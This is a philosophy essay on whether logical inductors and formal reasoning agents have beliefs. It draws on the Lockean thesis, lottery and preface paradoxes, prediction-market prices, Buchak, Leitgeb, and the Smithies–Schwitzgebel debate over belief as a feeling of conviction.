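Representationalists care more about what goes on inside an agent, which helps the case that the inductor has beliefs. In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) share Fodor's view that beliefs involve sentence-like representations. They look to psychology's generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs to find out what makes such a representation a belief.

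The algorithm in *Logical Induction* stores sentences. Each day it produces a finite list of sentences with their probabilities, which is meant to separate what a reasoner has already worked out from what she could work out with more effort. Most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count before they can say whether a long sum of ones is even. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose to tell people's stored beliefs from derived ones partly by reaction times, since we are usually quicker to confirm what we have stored. For the algorithm, we can read the list. A sentence missing from the list gets a probability of 0 by convention, which here has to be read as "no opinion", not "certainly false".

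The form of a representation matters too. People asked to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack of cards are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked for the non-diamonds and non-hearts. The cards are the same, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that the difference lies in how people represent the task. The inductor's prices are also sensitive to form, and it might price a sentence at 0.50 and its double negation at 0.60. One simple trader then buys a tenth of a share in the first and sells a tenth of a share in the second. Both shares must pay the same amount, so the trader gains a cent whether the sentence is true or false. Prices that left such gaps open indefinitely would be exploitable.

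But the psychological generalisations fit badly. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say people acquire beliefs automatically, feel discomfort at evidence against them, and revise their beliefs to relieve it. They also say beliefs grow stronger when left alone, and stronger still with repetition, and come to mind more easily the more often we use them. One of their examples is a 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, in which people did a tedious task and then agreed to tell others it was fun, for either $1 or $20. Those paid $1 later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. On this explanation, the lie clashed with their belief that they were good people, because a dollar was too little to justify it, and they eased the discomfort by coming to believe the task had been fun.

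A logical inductor updates automatically, but it doesn't bend its prices to relieve discomfort, and its price for a sentence doesn't rise just because time passes. If the laws of human psychology define belief, it has no beliefs. Nor would Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, if his mind happened to follow different laws. Philosophers call this objection chauvinism, and it is a good reason to treat the list as a description of human believers and not as a test for all believers. (It is also notable that an account which doesn't define belief by feeling gives a feeling such a regular part in how people change their minds.)

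The inductor does well if we keep only the general conditions that an agent should store structured representations, draw inferences from their form and revise them in response to evidence. A representationalist still has to explain why its list contains beliefs rather than desires, since a number from 0 to 1 beside a sentence could just as well measure how much someone wants it to be true. The best answer is that the inductor's numbers follow the proofs, because traders could exploit a price that ignored a disproof for ever. Ana, by contrast, can go on wishing that there were milk after she learns that there is none.

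### Adding choices and rewards

If the trouble is that the inductor doesn't choose, we could add a rule for choosing. The simplest is to maximise expected utility using its probabilities. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) reports that this fails for reasons Scott Garrabrant had pointed out, which concern claims about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. An agent never observes how much utility it would have got from an option it didn't take, so nothing corrects a mistaken estimate.

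A related problem arises when the rewards depend on the agent's own program. Suppose option A always gives a reward of 0.5, and option B gives 1 if the program chooses A on this problem and 0 if it chooses B. If the agent is sure it will choose A, B looks better, so it chooses B. If it is sure it will choose B, A looks better, so it chooses A. A deterministic agent that always maximises can't correctly predict its own choice here. Some randomness in its choices would avoid these difficulties, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require it.

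They start again with a different design, the boundedly rational inductive agent. In each round it faces a finite set of options, chooses one, estimates the reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has a stock of hypotheses, which are programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

1. Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run.
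2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and over those tests the total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Hypotheses bid for control of each round, and none can bid more than its wealth. The winner determines the agent's choice and estimate, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again, but the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero.

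For example, suppose the agent can take 0.4 for certain or bet on a binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The agent can't predict the digits better than chance. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and promises 0.9 will lose 0.4 on average each time its bid wins, and will soon be unable to afford its bids. One that recommends the bet and promises 0.49 will gain 0.01 on average, build up its wealth and outbid a hypothesis that recommends the certain 0.4. So the agent learns to bet. If the certain payment were 0.6, it would learn to take that instead.

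They prove that such an agent needs only slightly more computing time than its hypotheses are allowed. If one option in each round has a guaranteed payoff that an efficient program can identify, the agent's average reward will in the long run be at least the average of those guarantees. It will also be at least the average payoff of options that are unpredictable given the agent's computing power. In the puzzle about its own program, following the hypothesis "choose A and expect 0.5" always yields the predicted reward, so the agent comes to choose A in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. These results apply only in the long run, so the agent's first thousand estimates could be absurd.

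This agent does act, and its pursuit of reward plays at least part of the role of desire. Its estimates could therefore be beliefs about how much reward it will receive, but they aren't credences in sentences. When it takes the bet on π, an estimate of 0.5 matches a probability of 0.5 that the digit is 1. But when it takes a guaranteed reward of 0.6 instead, its estimate is 0.6, and it need not assign any probability to the digit being 1. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version of their criterion would give the agent the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

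The estimates also merge probability and value, which Stalnaker and Lewis need to keep apart. An estimate of 0.5 might reflect a guaranteed reward of 0.5 or an even chance of a reward of 1. Ana's belief that there is milk in the fridge can combine with a new desire straight away. If she learns that milk makes her ill, she will leave it in the fridge but still believe it is there. A single estimate of reward can't combine with a new desire in this way. A hypothesis might use separate probabilities and values in its internal calculations, but the theory doesn't require it.

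For this reason, an inductor with a decision rule would be the better candidate for having beliefs, despite the difficulties with choosing. A kitchen robot, for example, could have a camera, an inductor that assigns probabilities to sentences about the fridge, a separate scale of values and a little randomness in its choices. Given the same probability for "there is milk in the fridge", the robot would go to the fridge if it valued making milky coffee and keep away if it valued avoiding milk. The probability would then affect what the robot does, and a functionalist would have much less reason to deny that it believes there is milk.

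### Whose belief is a market price?

Even then, it may seem odd to credit the robot with a belief that comes out of a market. In markets where people bet on future events, the price need not be anyone's belief. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered contracts that pay a dollar if an event occurs, alongside contracts that pay a dollar if it doesn't. He assumed that traders maximise their expected winnings, can't influence the price individually and have budgets unrelated to their opinions. Each then spends everything on whichever contract looks cheap to her, and the market balances when

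$$\pi = P(q > \pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the price and the right-hand side is the share of traders whose credence $q$ is above it.

Take 100 traders with a dollar each. Sixty have a credence of 0.65 in the event and forty have a credence of 0.05. At a price of 0.60, the sixty spend $60 on contracts for the event and get 100 of them. The forty spend $40 on contracts against it, at 0.40 each, and also get 100. In Manski's market the supply of each contract is 100 too, so 0.60 is the equilibrium price. But the traders' average credence is

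$$0.6 \times 0.65 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.41.$$

Nobody in this market has a credence of 0.60, and on average the traders think the event will probably not happen. If the sixty became almost certain of it, with a credence of 0.99, the average would rise to 0.614 and the price would not move. In general, we can infer from a price of $\pi$ only that the average lies between $\pi^2$ and $2\pi - \pi^2$, so a price of 0.60 allows any average from 0.36 to 0.84. An earlier version of the paper, Manski (2004), applies this to a real contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power by June 2003. It cost 75 cents in October 2002, so on these assumptions the traders' average credence was somewhere between 0.56 and 0.94.

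The result depends heavily on how traders feel about risk. If they maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, they hedge, and the price equals the average credence weighted by budget, which would be 0.41 for the same hundred people. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2005) argue in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that prices are usually close to the average belief in a broad class of models. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objected that defenders of these markets had only ever claimed that the price predicts events well. That is a fair defence of prediction markets, but a price can predict events well without being a belief, just as a barometer reading can.

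The gap Manski describes between price and average opinion can't arise in a logical inductor, because its traders have no opinions to average. A trader is a rule that turns the history of prices into orders to buy and sell. One that compares a sentence with its double negation can profit when their prices differ, without representing what the sentence means or how likely it is to be true. The algorithm gives it a budget, but this is only a number in a calculation, and, like the inductor, the trader has no desire for money. Manski's traders spend everything they have at the equilibrium price, whereas the inductor sets prices at which its simulated traders would hardly trade at all.

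An inductor's traders have no beliefs, so its price neither misrepresents their beliefs nor counts as a belief because of them. If the price is a belief, it belongs to the whole system, just as Ana's belief that there is milk in the fridge belongs to her and not to any of her neurons.

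## Is a high probability the same as believing?

Suppose the kitchen robot's probabilities are its credences, and it gives a probability of 0.97 to there being milk in the fridge. According to the Lockean thesis, it also believes that there is milk if and only if 0.97 is above the threshold for belief, some number $t$ below 1. Philosophers often attribute the idea to John Locke. *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* describes a version in which the context fixes the threshold. If the thesis is right and a logical inductor's prices are credences, we can determine its full beliefs from its prices.

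### A lottery in the digits of π

Three consecutive digits of π form one of 1,000 possible strings, from 000 to 999. If the digits are so far out that no efficient method predicts them, a logical inductor that has learned how often such strings turn up gives each string a probability of about 0.001. It therefore gives a probability of about 0.999 to "the string is not 417", and to the same sentence about every other string. It also gives a probability of about 1 to the easily proved sentence that one of the 1,000 strings occurs. If believing a sentence means giving it a probability of at least 0.99, the inductor believes of each string that it does not occur, and also believes that one of them does, so these 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true.

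This is a version of Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, with strings in place of tickets. We get a contradiction if we add the conjunction principle, that someone ought to believe the conjunction of the things she believes. Buchak (2014) points out in *Belief, Credence, and Norms* that no threshold $t$ below 1 avoids the problem, because a fair lottery with more than $1/(1-t)$ tickets recreates it. If we raise the threshold to 0.999999, a block of seven digits is enough. Adding an exception for lotteries doesn't help either, at least if the exception mentions only formal features of the agent's credences. Igor Douven and Timothy Williamson showed that such rules fail in modified lotteries.

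If belief instead required a credence of 1, Ana would believe hardly anything about her fridge, since that credence would commit her to risking her house to win a penny in a bet on the milk. A logical inductor would end up believing only theorems, because the probability it assigns to an unprovable sentence does not converge to 1.

The paradox is temporary for any one block of digits, because the deductive process eventually supplies the digits and the prices adjust to match. By then there are later blocks that the inductor can't yet predict.

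David Makinson's preface paradox leads to the same trouble without a lottery. A historian has checked every claim in her long book and believes each of them. She also knows that long books contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers surely does too. Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims and she gives each a credence of 0.995. Her credence that they are all true is

$$0.995^{1000} \approx 0.007,$$

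so her credence that at least one is false is about 0.993. At a threshold of 0.99, she believes each claim and believes that one of them is wrong.

It is much easier to deny that anyone should believe a particular lottery ticket will lose than to deny that the historian should believe what she has carefully checked. Logical inductors face a similar problem, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that they are well calibrated in the long run. If an inductor keeps assigning a probability of about 0.995 to the sentences in an efficiently generated list, and the proportion of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 99.5 per cent, so we should expect about five falsehoods in every thousand.

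### Buses, blame and bare statistics

Buchak objects to the Lockean thesis without relying on the conjunction principle, by comparing two accidents. In the first, a standard example in legal scholarship, a blue bus hits a woman's car at night. The Blue Bus Company runs 80 per cent of the blue buses in town and the Red Bus Company runs the rest, so it is reasonable to have a credence of 0.80 that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the second, the bus is green, and two companies each run half of the green buses. A witness who is wrong a quarter of the time identifies the bus as the Green Bus Company's, which supports a credence of 0.75.

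In a civil case the plaintiff has to prove her claim only by a preponderance of the evidence, which lawyers often take to mean a probability above one half. Yet most courts would reject the claim in the blue-bus case because the evidence is merely statistical, while Buchak speculates that the claim against the Green Bus Company would succeed. She thinks our beliefs should follow the same pattern, so we should believe that the Green Bus Company's bus hit the car but have no belief about whose blue bus it was, even though our credence is higher in the blue case. If 0.75 seems too low for belief, we can raise both credences and keep the one in the blue case higher.

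She gives a similar example about a stolen phone. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room, and men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The statistics support a credence of about 0.91 that Jake took it, and someone betting only for money should bet that he did. But he could fairly object that this is evidence about men and not about him. If men and women were equally likely to steal, and a witness who is 90 per cent reliable said they saw Jake take the phone, we could believe that he did.

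Buchak's tentative explanation is causal. If Jake is guilty, his guilt may have caused the witness's report or a guilty look on his face, but it didn't cause him to be a man. A probability function need not reflect this difference, since it can assign the same high probability to his guilt given that he looks guilty as given that he is a man.

Perhaps the difference lies in how well each credence would withstand new evidence. To test this, Buchak adds an independent witness, right three times out of four, who names the other company. The credence in the Blue Bus Company's responsibility becomes

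$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.80}{0.25 \times 0.80 + 0.75 \times 0.20} \approx 0.57,$$

while the credence in the Green Bus Company's falls to 0.50. So the statistical credence is no more fragile.

She then argues that we can't do without belief, because we need it for blame. If Ana is 99 per cent sure, and believes, that someone stole a chocolate bar, she blames him a little. If she is 20 per cent sure that someone robbed a hungry orphan, she doesn't blame him at all, even though the severity of the offence multiplied by her credence may be much greater than for the chocolate bar. Ana blames someone only if she believes he did it, and then blames him more for a more severe offence.

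A defender of credence can treat blame as a decision that depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Blaming an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one off, especially for a serious offence, so we should require a higher credence before blaming someone for it. To deal with the phone example, we could also assign a disutility to condemning a person on statistics alone. Buchak replies that a high enough credence could outweigh any finite disutility, whereas we never think it right to blame someone only because 99.9 per cent of people like him steal. She concedes that a very large finite disutility might require only a modest revision of our practices.

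Not everyone shares Buchak's intuitions. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction or a civil ruling. Our reluctance to rely on them may be partly moral, since Buchak accepts that a doctor may use statistics about a patient's group to choose a drug. But morality can't be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appears where nobody is accused. Kelly, a contestant on a game show, is 95 per cent sure that she won't win, because a rival who hates her picks the winner. She then learns that a fair draw with 100 tickets decides the winner instead. Her credence that she won't win rises to 99 per cent, yet according to Buchak she stops believing it and believes only that she almost certainly won't.

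The inductor's evidence about the string 417 is also statistical. Its price reflects only how often sentences of that kind are true, not anything about this particular block of digits. Buchak's causal explanation does not carry over directly, because digits of π don't cause anything. The nearest equivalent is that the result of a calculation depends on which digits are there, whereas the overall frequency would support the same price for any string. An inductor responds to both kinds of evidence, but we can't tell from a price of 0.999 which kind produced it. If Buchak is right, we cannot identify the inductor's full beliefs from its prices alone.

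### Knowledge and taking as settled

Another explanation of the lottery appeals to the knowledge norm, that one should fully believe a proposition only if one knows it. Most people would deny that a ticket holder knows before the draw that her ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. On this norm, she should not fully believe that it will lose, even though her credence should be very high. The inductor likewise should not believe that 417 is absent until the deductive process has supplied the digits.

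The norm works less well for the preface. If one of the historian's claims is false, she breaks the norm by believing it, but has no way to tell which claim it is. If all of them are true and she knows each one, she could apparently deduce that the whole book is true, and so come to know something she had given a credence of 0.007.

Brian Weatherson (2024) describes belief as taking something to be settled, which connects what belief is to the norms on it. In his example, two baseball fans each choose between two free bets. One pays $50 if the Red Sox win the World Series this year. The other pays $60 if this year's winner is the team that won in 2004, which was the Red Sox. Sully takes it as given that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees that the second bet can't do worse and might do better. Mack wonders whether they won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004 is very likely, and concludes that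 the second bet will very probably do better. Both choose the second bet, but only Sully has ruled out its being another year.

Weatherson proposes that a person believes something only if she would be disposed to take it as given in some possible decision. A logical inductor makes no decisions, so it fails this test. The sentences that the deductive process has proved come closest to being settled for it. When we ask whether a trader has exploited the inductor, we value the trader's shares only in ways that are consistent with the proofs so far. A price of 0.999, however, leaves open that the sentence is false. If the inductor has anything like full beliefs, the proved sentences are therefore better candidates than the sentences with high prices.

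We could give the kitchen robot full beliefs of this kind. One design would, in every decision, consider the possibility that there is no milk, weighted by 0.03. Another would ignore that possibility in everyday decisions and consider it again when a mistake would be serious. Only the second robot takes it as given that there is milk, and this difference doesn't depend on what either robot feels. Weatherson thinks that we too usually go from treating something as true to treating it as merely probable "without any significant phenomenology" (without our noticeably feeling the change).

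### Keeping a threshold

The most direct way to save the Lockean thesis is to give up the conjunction principle. The historian may then believe each claim in her book without believing that they are all true. But a valid argument from things she believes can then lead to a conclusion she doesn't believe. For example, at a threshold of 0.99, the inductor believes that none of nine chosen strings occurs, because the probability is 0.991, but it doesn't believe the same of ten. Formal theories of full belief usually rule this out because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require an agent's beliefs to be consistent and to include everything that follows from them.

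If a full belief is just a probability above a threshold such as 0.99, a logical inductor has many full beliefs and needs no feelings to have them. But calling them beliefs adds no information beyond the probabilities. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would give the inductor thousands more beliefs without changing how it works.

In *The Stability of Belief*, Hannes Leitgeb keeps both the threshold and the conjunction principle by requiring a rational agent's credence to be stably high. Roughly, a proposition is stable if learning anything consistent with it would leave its probability above one half. The agent picks a stable proposition and believes exactly what follows from it. The threshold then has to fit that proposition.

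Ana's original table shows how this works. It gives 0.70 to milk without a carton in the bin, 0.10 to milk with one, 0.15 to a carton without milk and 0.05 to neither. Consider three thresholds:

- At 0.60, she believes there is milk and no carton in the bin, and everything that follows from this. That proposition is stable, because any evidence consistent with it leaves its probability at 0.70 or higher.
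- At 0.75, she believes that there is milk (0.80) and that there is either milk or a carton but not both (0.85). Together these imply that there is milk and no carton, which has a probability of only 0.70. She breaks the conjunction principle, so Leitgeb rules this threshold out.
- At 0.92, she believes only that there is milk or a carton or both, which has a probability of 0.95. This is stable too. The worst evidence for it would leave just "milk and a carton" and "neither", and its probability would still be 0.10 / 0.15, or about 0.67.

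So her beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction whether the threshold is 0.60 or 0.92, but she believes there is milk only if it is 0.60. Her credences do not determine which threshold she should use.

In the π lottery, the theory gives the cautious answer that the inductor believes only that one of the strings occurs. If the inductor also believed that the string was not 417, it could then learn that the string was either 417 or 582, which is consistent with that belief, and the probability of "not 417" would drop to one half. The same argument applies to every other string.

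But this result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we ask only whether the string is 417, there are two possibilities, and "not 417" is stable at 0.999. A person's interests might determine which question to ask, but an inductor has none. The result is also sensitive to small errors. If the inductor priced 417 at 0.0005 and spread the rest evenly, learning that the string was 417 or 582 would leave "not 417" at about 0.67. "Not 417" would then be stable, so the inductor could fully believe it because it had mispriced 417 by a twentieth of a cent. And since an inductor's prices are only roughly coherent on any given day, someone would have to make them coherent before the theory could apply.

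Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, argues that rational belief can't be stably high credence. One reason is that statistics and testimony can produce the same pattern of probabilities. With only two companies to consider, "it was the Blue Bus Company" is stable at 0.80 given the statistics, just as "it was the Green Bus Company" is stable at 0.75 given the testimony. Leitgeb has shown how to combine a probability threshold with logically coherent beliefs, but his stability condition can't distinguish these two cases.

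### Is ordinary belief weak?

These problems arise partly because philosophers set a high standard for belief. *Belief is weak* (Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre 2016) argues that in the everyday sense, believing something requires only thinking it likely, which is compatible with fairly little confidence. A television pundit who says "I think Tranmere will win the league" may mean only that Tranmere have a better chance than any other team. In a league of twenty teams, her credence could be barely above 0.05.

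Part of the evidence is linguistic. "I don't think it will rain" normally means the speaker thinks it won't, whereas "I'm not certain it will rain" doesn't mean she is certain it won't. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre take this as a sign that "think" and "believe" express a weak attitude. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that English has other expressions for attributing belief that behave differently, so the weakness of these two verbs doesn't show that our ordinary concept is weak. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* raises a separate problem about belief in conditional statements.

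If belief is weak, it is unsurprising that beliefs about a lottery can be inconsistent. A logical inductor whose prices are credences also believes a great deal, including any unproved conjecture to which it gives a probability of 0.70. Belief in this sense doesn't require a feeling of conviction, which would even be out of place in the pundit, who isn't convinced that Tranmere will win.

Weatherson treats weak belief as a separate topic from his own. He is interested in the state that amounts to knowledge when all goes well, and the pundit can't reasonably think she knows who will win. He says philosophers of action also need the stronger notion. If someone intends to catch a train and believes she can do so only by leaving now, she is incoherent if she doesn't intend to leave. If her best guess is merely that she must leave now, she may hesitate without being incoherent. The argument that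 belief is weak may therefore be right about the English word without supporting the Lockean thesis as an account of full belief.

### Which attitude comes first?

Some philosophers hold that credence is primary and that we derive facts about belief from it. The Lockean thesis and Leitgeb's theory are both compatible with this view, though Leitgeb's also needs a choice of threshold. The view fits formal agents well because their definitions supply only probabilities. Whether a logical inductor has full beliefs then depends on the rule for deriving them, and none of the rules above involves feeling. Defenders of this view must explain away cases, such as the buses, in which belief doesn't seem to depend on credence alone.

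Others take belief to be more basic than credence and treat a credence as a belief about probability. On this view, having a credence of 0.10 that a digit is a 7 means fully believing that there is a 10 per cent chance of it. But this belief can't always be about physical chance. In one of Buchak's examples, someone knows that a coin is biased 80 per cent towards either heads or tails, and her evidence is equally balanced between the two. Her credence in heads is 0.50, but she is certain that the coin's chance of landing heads is not 0.50. Her belief would have to be about what her evidence supports. A cat can be fairly sure there is a mouse behind the fridge, but a belief about evidence seems too sophisticated for a cat.

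Logical inductors assign prices to sentences about their own prices, and learn to do so accurately. An inductor might assign a price of nearly 1 to the sentence that its price for "the digit is a 7" lies between 0.09 and 0.11. But this second price is a full belief about the first only if a high price is enough for full belief. If an agent must have full beliefs before it can have credences, the inductor's prices can't be credences unless it has some other state that counts as believing. A defender of this view would have to say what that state is, and could identify it by its role or by how it feels.

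*Credal accuracy and knowledge* treats these two programmes as claims about which norms depend on which, and distinguishes them from a third position, Independence, which holds that there are norms for belief and norms for credence and that neither set depends on the other. Its example is Buchak, who thinks the same evidence determines rational belief and rational credence separately, and that the two usually agree because most evidence that supports one also supports the other. Jackson (2020), in *Belief, Credence, and Evidence*, explores the related suggestion that some kinds of evidence should change our credences more than our beliefs. Greco observes in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability* that it has become common to treat belief and credence as worth studying in their own right instead of reducing one to the other.

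If belief and credence are separate attitudes, they may support conflicting actions. Buchak imagines a shopkeeper who wonders whether to keep a close eye on a teenager because many teenagers shoplift. His credence that she will steal may make watching her the better choice, but watching her comes close to treating her as a thief, and he doesn't believe she is one. Buchak thinks we really are torn in such cases, so she can count the conflict in favour of her view.

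Buchak also suggests why we might need both attitudes. When we bet, we weigh every possibility at once by its probability and value, but when we blame someone, we first settle what happened and then consider how bad it was. A logical inductor provides the probabilities needed for betting, but no part of it carries out the process used in blaming. The robot that sometimes takes milk as given does a little of this. To have full beliefs in Buchak's sense, it would also have to settle questions in a way that depended on the kind of evidence it had, and no threshold on its probabilities could guarantee that.

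Blame often involves a feeling, but none of this makes belief a feeling. Buchak suggests that resentment may partly consist in representing someone as guilty, and fear in representing something as dangerous. If so, these emotions depend on beliefs that a robot could have without feeling either emotion. On Smithies's theory, though, the robot would have to be disposed to feel convinced, not just highly confident, to have those beliefs.

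## Is belief a feeling of conviction?

Smithies holds that feeling convinced, or being disposed to feel convinced, is both sufficient and necessary for belief. These two claims need separate arguments. In "Belief as a Feeling of Conviction", he argues only for sufficiency and refers to his earlier work for necessity. Schwitzgebel defends a weaker claim than either, that feelings are one of several elements of belief.

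Smithies's chapter is about full belief, not credence. He treats the two as belonging to the same general kind, with overlapping norms, but thinks the knowledge norm applies only to full belief. Ramsey's doubts about measuring feelings are no objection to his view, since he doesn't try to match a feeling to every credence from 0 to 1.

### What conviction feels like

Smithies recalls feeling doubtful at first that Joe Biden would beat Donald Trump in the American presidential election of November 2020. He grew more confident as the votes came in, and when the decisive results arrived a few days later, he felt convinced. The matter now seemed settled, though official confirmation was still weeks away. Conviction can also come without deliberation, as when it suddenly occurs to you that you left your wallet at home.

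He makes three assumptions about this feeling:

1. It is cognitive and not sensory, like feelings of understanding and doubt.
2. It differs from the feelings that go with other attitudes to the same content, such as confidence and doubt.
3. It varies with content. Feeling convinced that Biden won is unlike feeling convinced that he lost, or that he won if the count in one state was right. So conviction isn't a general glow that could accompany any thought, or none.

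Smithies qualifies the last assumption slightly, because two people whose experiences are exactly alike might be thinking about different things if their surroundings differ. He doesn't defend the assumptions in the chapter. He argues there against people who accept that the feeling exists but deny that having it is enough for belief.

### The madman and the Martian

Functionalists rejected the idea that a belief is a particular kind of brain state because it would exclude believers with a different physiology, such as Martians. Smithies accuses functionalists of a similar chauvinism for excluding believers whose states have odd causes and effects.

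Lewis had taken this problem seriously. He thought there might be a madman who feels pain just as we do, but whose pain has very different causes and effects. He allowed the same for beliefs, so a man called Karl might believe himself a fool even if the best interpretation of Karl, considered on his own, would not include that belief. Lewis proposed that a madman can have a belief by being in the physical state that normally plays the role of that belief in others of his kind.

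Smithies's argument against this runs roughly as follows:

1. A Martian could share our beliefs despite being physically unlike us, so no particular physical state is essential to belief.
2. We can conceive of a madman who shares our beliefs although his states don't play the usual roles.
3. We can also conceive of a mad Martian, the only one of his kind, who shares our beliefs and differs from us in both ways.
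4. Functionalists can't count him as a believer. His states don't play the right role in him, and he belongs to no population in which they normally do.
5. We can conceive of him as a believer because we know from our own experience what it is like to feel convinced, and can imagine that he feels the same.
6. So our concept of belief is not the concept of a functional role, and someone can satisfy it just by feeling convinced.

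On Lewis's view, the solitary Martian has no beliefs, but an exact duplicate living among suitable Martians could have them. Lewis admitted that this was awkward. It seems wrong that what Karl believes should depend on how other people work, but Lewis saw no acceptable way for a functionalist to avoid this. Choosing a different role doesn't help, because whether a functionalist defines belief by its part in inference, action, assertion or responding to evidence, we can imagine someone whose convictions don't play that part.

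The argument is more persuasive for pain than for belief. If something hurts, it is hard to see what else it would need to be pain. But Ana feels convinced of very few of her beliefs at any given moment, so it is less obvious that a feeling could make something a belief. A functionalist can therefore accept that we can imagine a Martian who feels as we do when convinced, but deny that this amounts to imagining a believer. The argument is also strongest against a theory like Lewis's, which tries to analyse our ordinary concept. Schwitzgebel recommends a concept because it is useful and accepts that it may not quite match ordinary usage, so he can give less weight to intuitions about solitary Martians.

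### Karl's delusion

Smithies gives a second argument that the feeling is a belief, using his own version of Karl. This Karl feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse. He has little evidence for this and plenty against it. Real people with this condition, the Capgras delusion, may act on their conviction in some ways. Smithies stipulates that Karl's conviction affects nothing else, so it doesn't make him anxious or lead him to call the police.

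The argument has two premises:

1. All feelings of conviction, and all dispositions to have them, are subject to the doxastic norms.
2. All mental states that are subject to those norms are beliefs.
3. Therefore, all feelings of conviction, and all dispositions to have them, are beliefs.

Smithies supports the first premise by pointing out that Karl is irrational in two ways. He is convinced of something without adequate evidence, and he is completely unmoved by that conviction. He would not need evidence if he were only imagining an impostor, or supposing for the sake of argument that there was one, so the norms for imagining and supposing can't explain what is wrong with him. The second premise relies on Smithies's proposal that we should identify belief by its norms before arguing about its nature.

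Some philosophers hold that delusions are a kind of imagining or acceptance. Smithies replies that they would have to say that deluded people don't really feel convinced and are mistaken about their own experience. That is possible, but it would need a good deal of evidence. It can't be true of Karl, because the example stipulates that he feels convinced.

A better objection is that we also criticise emotions for not fitting the evidence. It is unreasonable to be terrified of a harmless cockroach, but terror isn't a belief. Smithies accepts that emotions have their own norms. An opponent could say that an isolated feeling of conviction, like fear, should fit the evidence but is not a belief until it is connected to the rest of the person's mind. Smithies can answer that conviction is subject to all the norms of belief, including that it should be consistent with other beliefs and guide action.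 This answer is reasonable about evidence and consistency. But someone who doubts that Karl's feeling is a belief may also doubt that it should guide his actions, so that part of the answer is unlikely to persuade her.

### Juliet and the cluster of dispositions

Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, compares having a belief to having a personality trait. A hot-tempered person tends to respond angrily to small provocations, feel frustrated quickly and cool off slowly. Someone who fits enough of this pattern is hot-tempered, and there is no further fact about whether she "really" is. Ana's belief about the milk is a similar pattern of behavioural, cognitive and phenomenal dispositions. Phenomenal dispositions are dispositions to have experiences such as surprise.

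She may have an excuse for departing from the pattern. If she doesn't offer a guest milk because she is saving it for breakfast, that isn't evidence against her belief.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief on this account. Schwitzgebel allows that a disposition to feel assent to a sentence may seem close to sufficient, but people can feel assent to a sentence they don't really understand, or when they are deceiving themselves.

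Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and argues sincerely and forcefully that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of term, black students never look bright to her. An insightful comment from one of them surprises her more than the same comment from a white or Asian student would, and this bias affects her grading. When she helps hire an office manager, it takes more evidence to convince her that a black applicant is intelligent.

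If a disposition to feel convinced is sufficient for belief, Juliet believes that all races are equally intelligent. Schwitzgebel considers her an in-between case. We can fairly say that she believes in equality if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, and that she doesn't if one black student is advising another about whether to take her class. A careful description would set out her dispositions without giving either answer.

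Schwitzgebel gives the example of Geraldine, who sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana when she is at lunch with a friend, but sees through his denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. She is quite confident in each situation, so a middling credence, such as 0.6, would misdescribe her in both.

Smithies gives three reasons for saying that Juliet does believe in equality:

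- She sincerely asserts it and understands what she is saying, and sincere assertions express beliefs.
- She knows that it is true, and knowledge requires belief.
- Her conviction is the rational response to her evidence, and the rational response to such evidence is to believe.

Schwitzgebel rejects the assumptions behind the first two. He suggests that sincerity might require only a judgment, and that knowledge is a capacity whereas belief is a tendency. In one of his examples, a driver reads that a bridge is closed but heads for it the next morning out of habit. His wife could fairly tell him, "You know the bridge is closed", although he only partly behaves as if he believes it. Smithies replies that if judgment takes over belief's role in assertion, knowledge and rationality, there is little reason left to care about belief.

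They also disagree about the moral effects of each description. Schwitzgebel worries that if holding the right opinions when we reflect is enough for having the right beliefs, we will too easily think ourselves free of racism. Smithies answers that we can ascribe a belief to Juliet without praising her, and can then criticise her for failing to live up to it. He adds the case of Julian, who feels convinced that his own race is superior but never treats anyone differently. On Schwitzgebel's account, both are in-between cases, though Juliet has responded well to the evidence and Julian has not.

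This is less damaging than Smithies suggests, because Schwitzgebel can still describe how their dispositions differ and say that only Julian's judgment is irrational. But he can't express the difference by saying that one of them believes in equality and the other doesn't. To that extent, Smithies and Schwitzgebel disagree about which use of the word "belief" serves us best, and both accept that this is a large part of their dispute.

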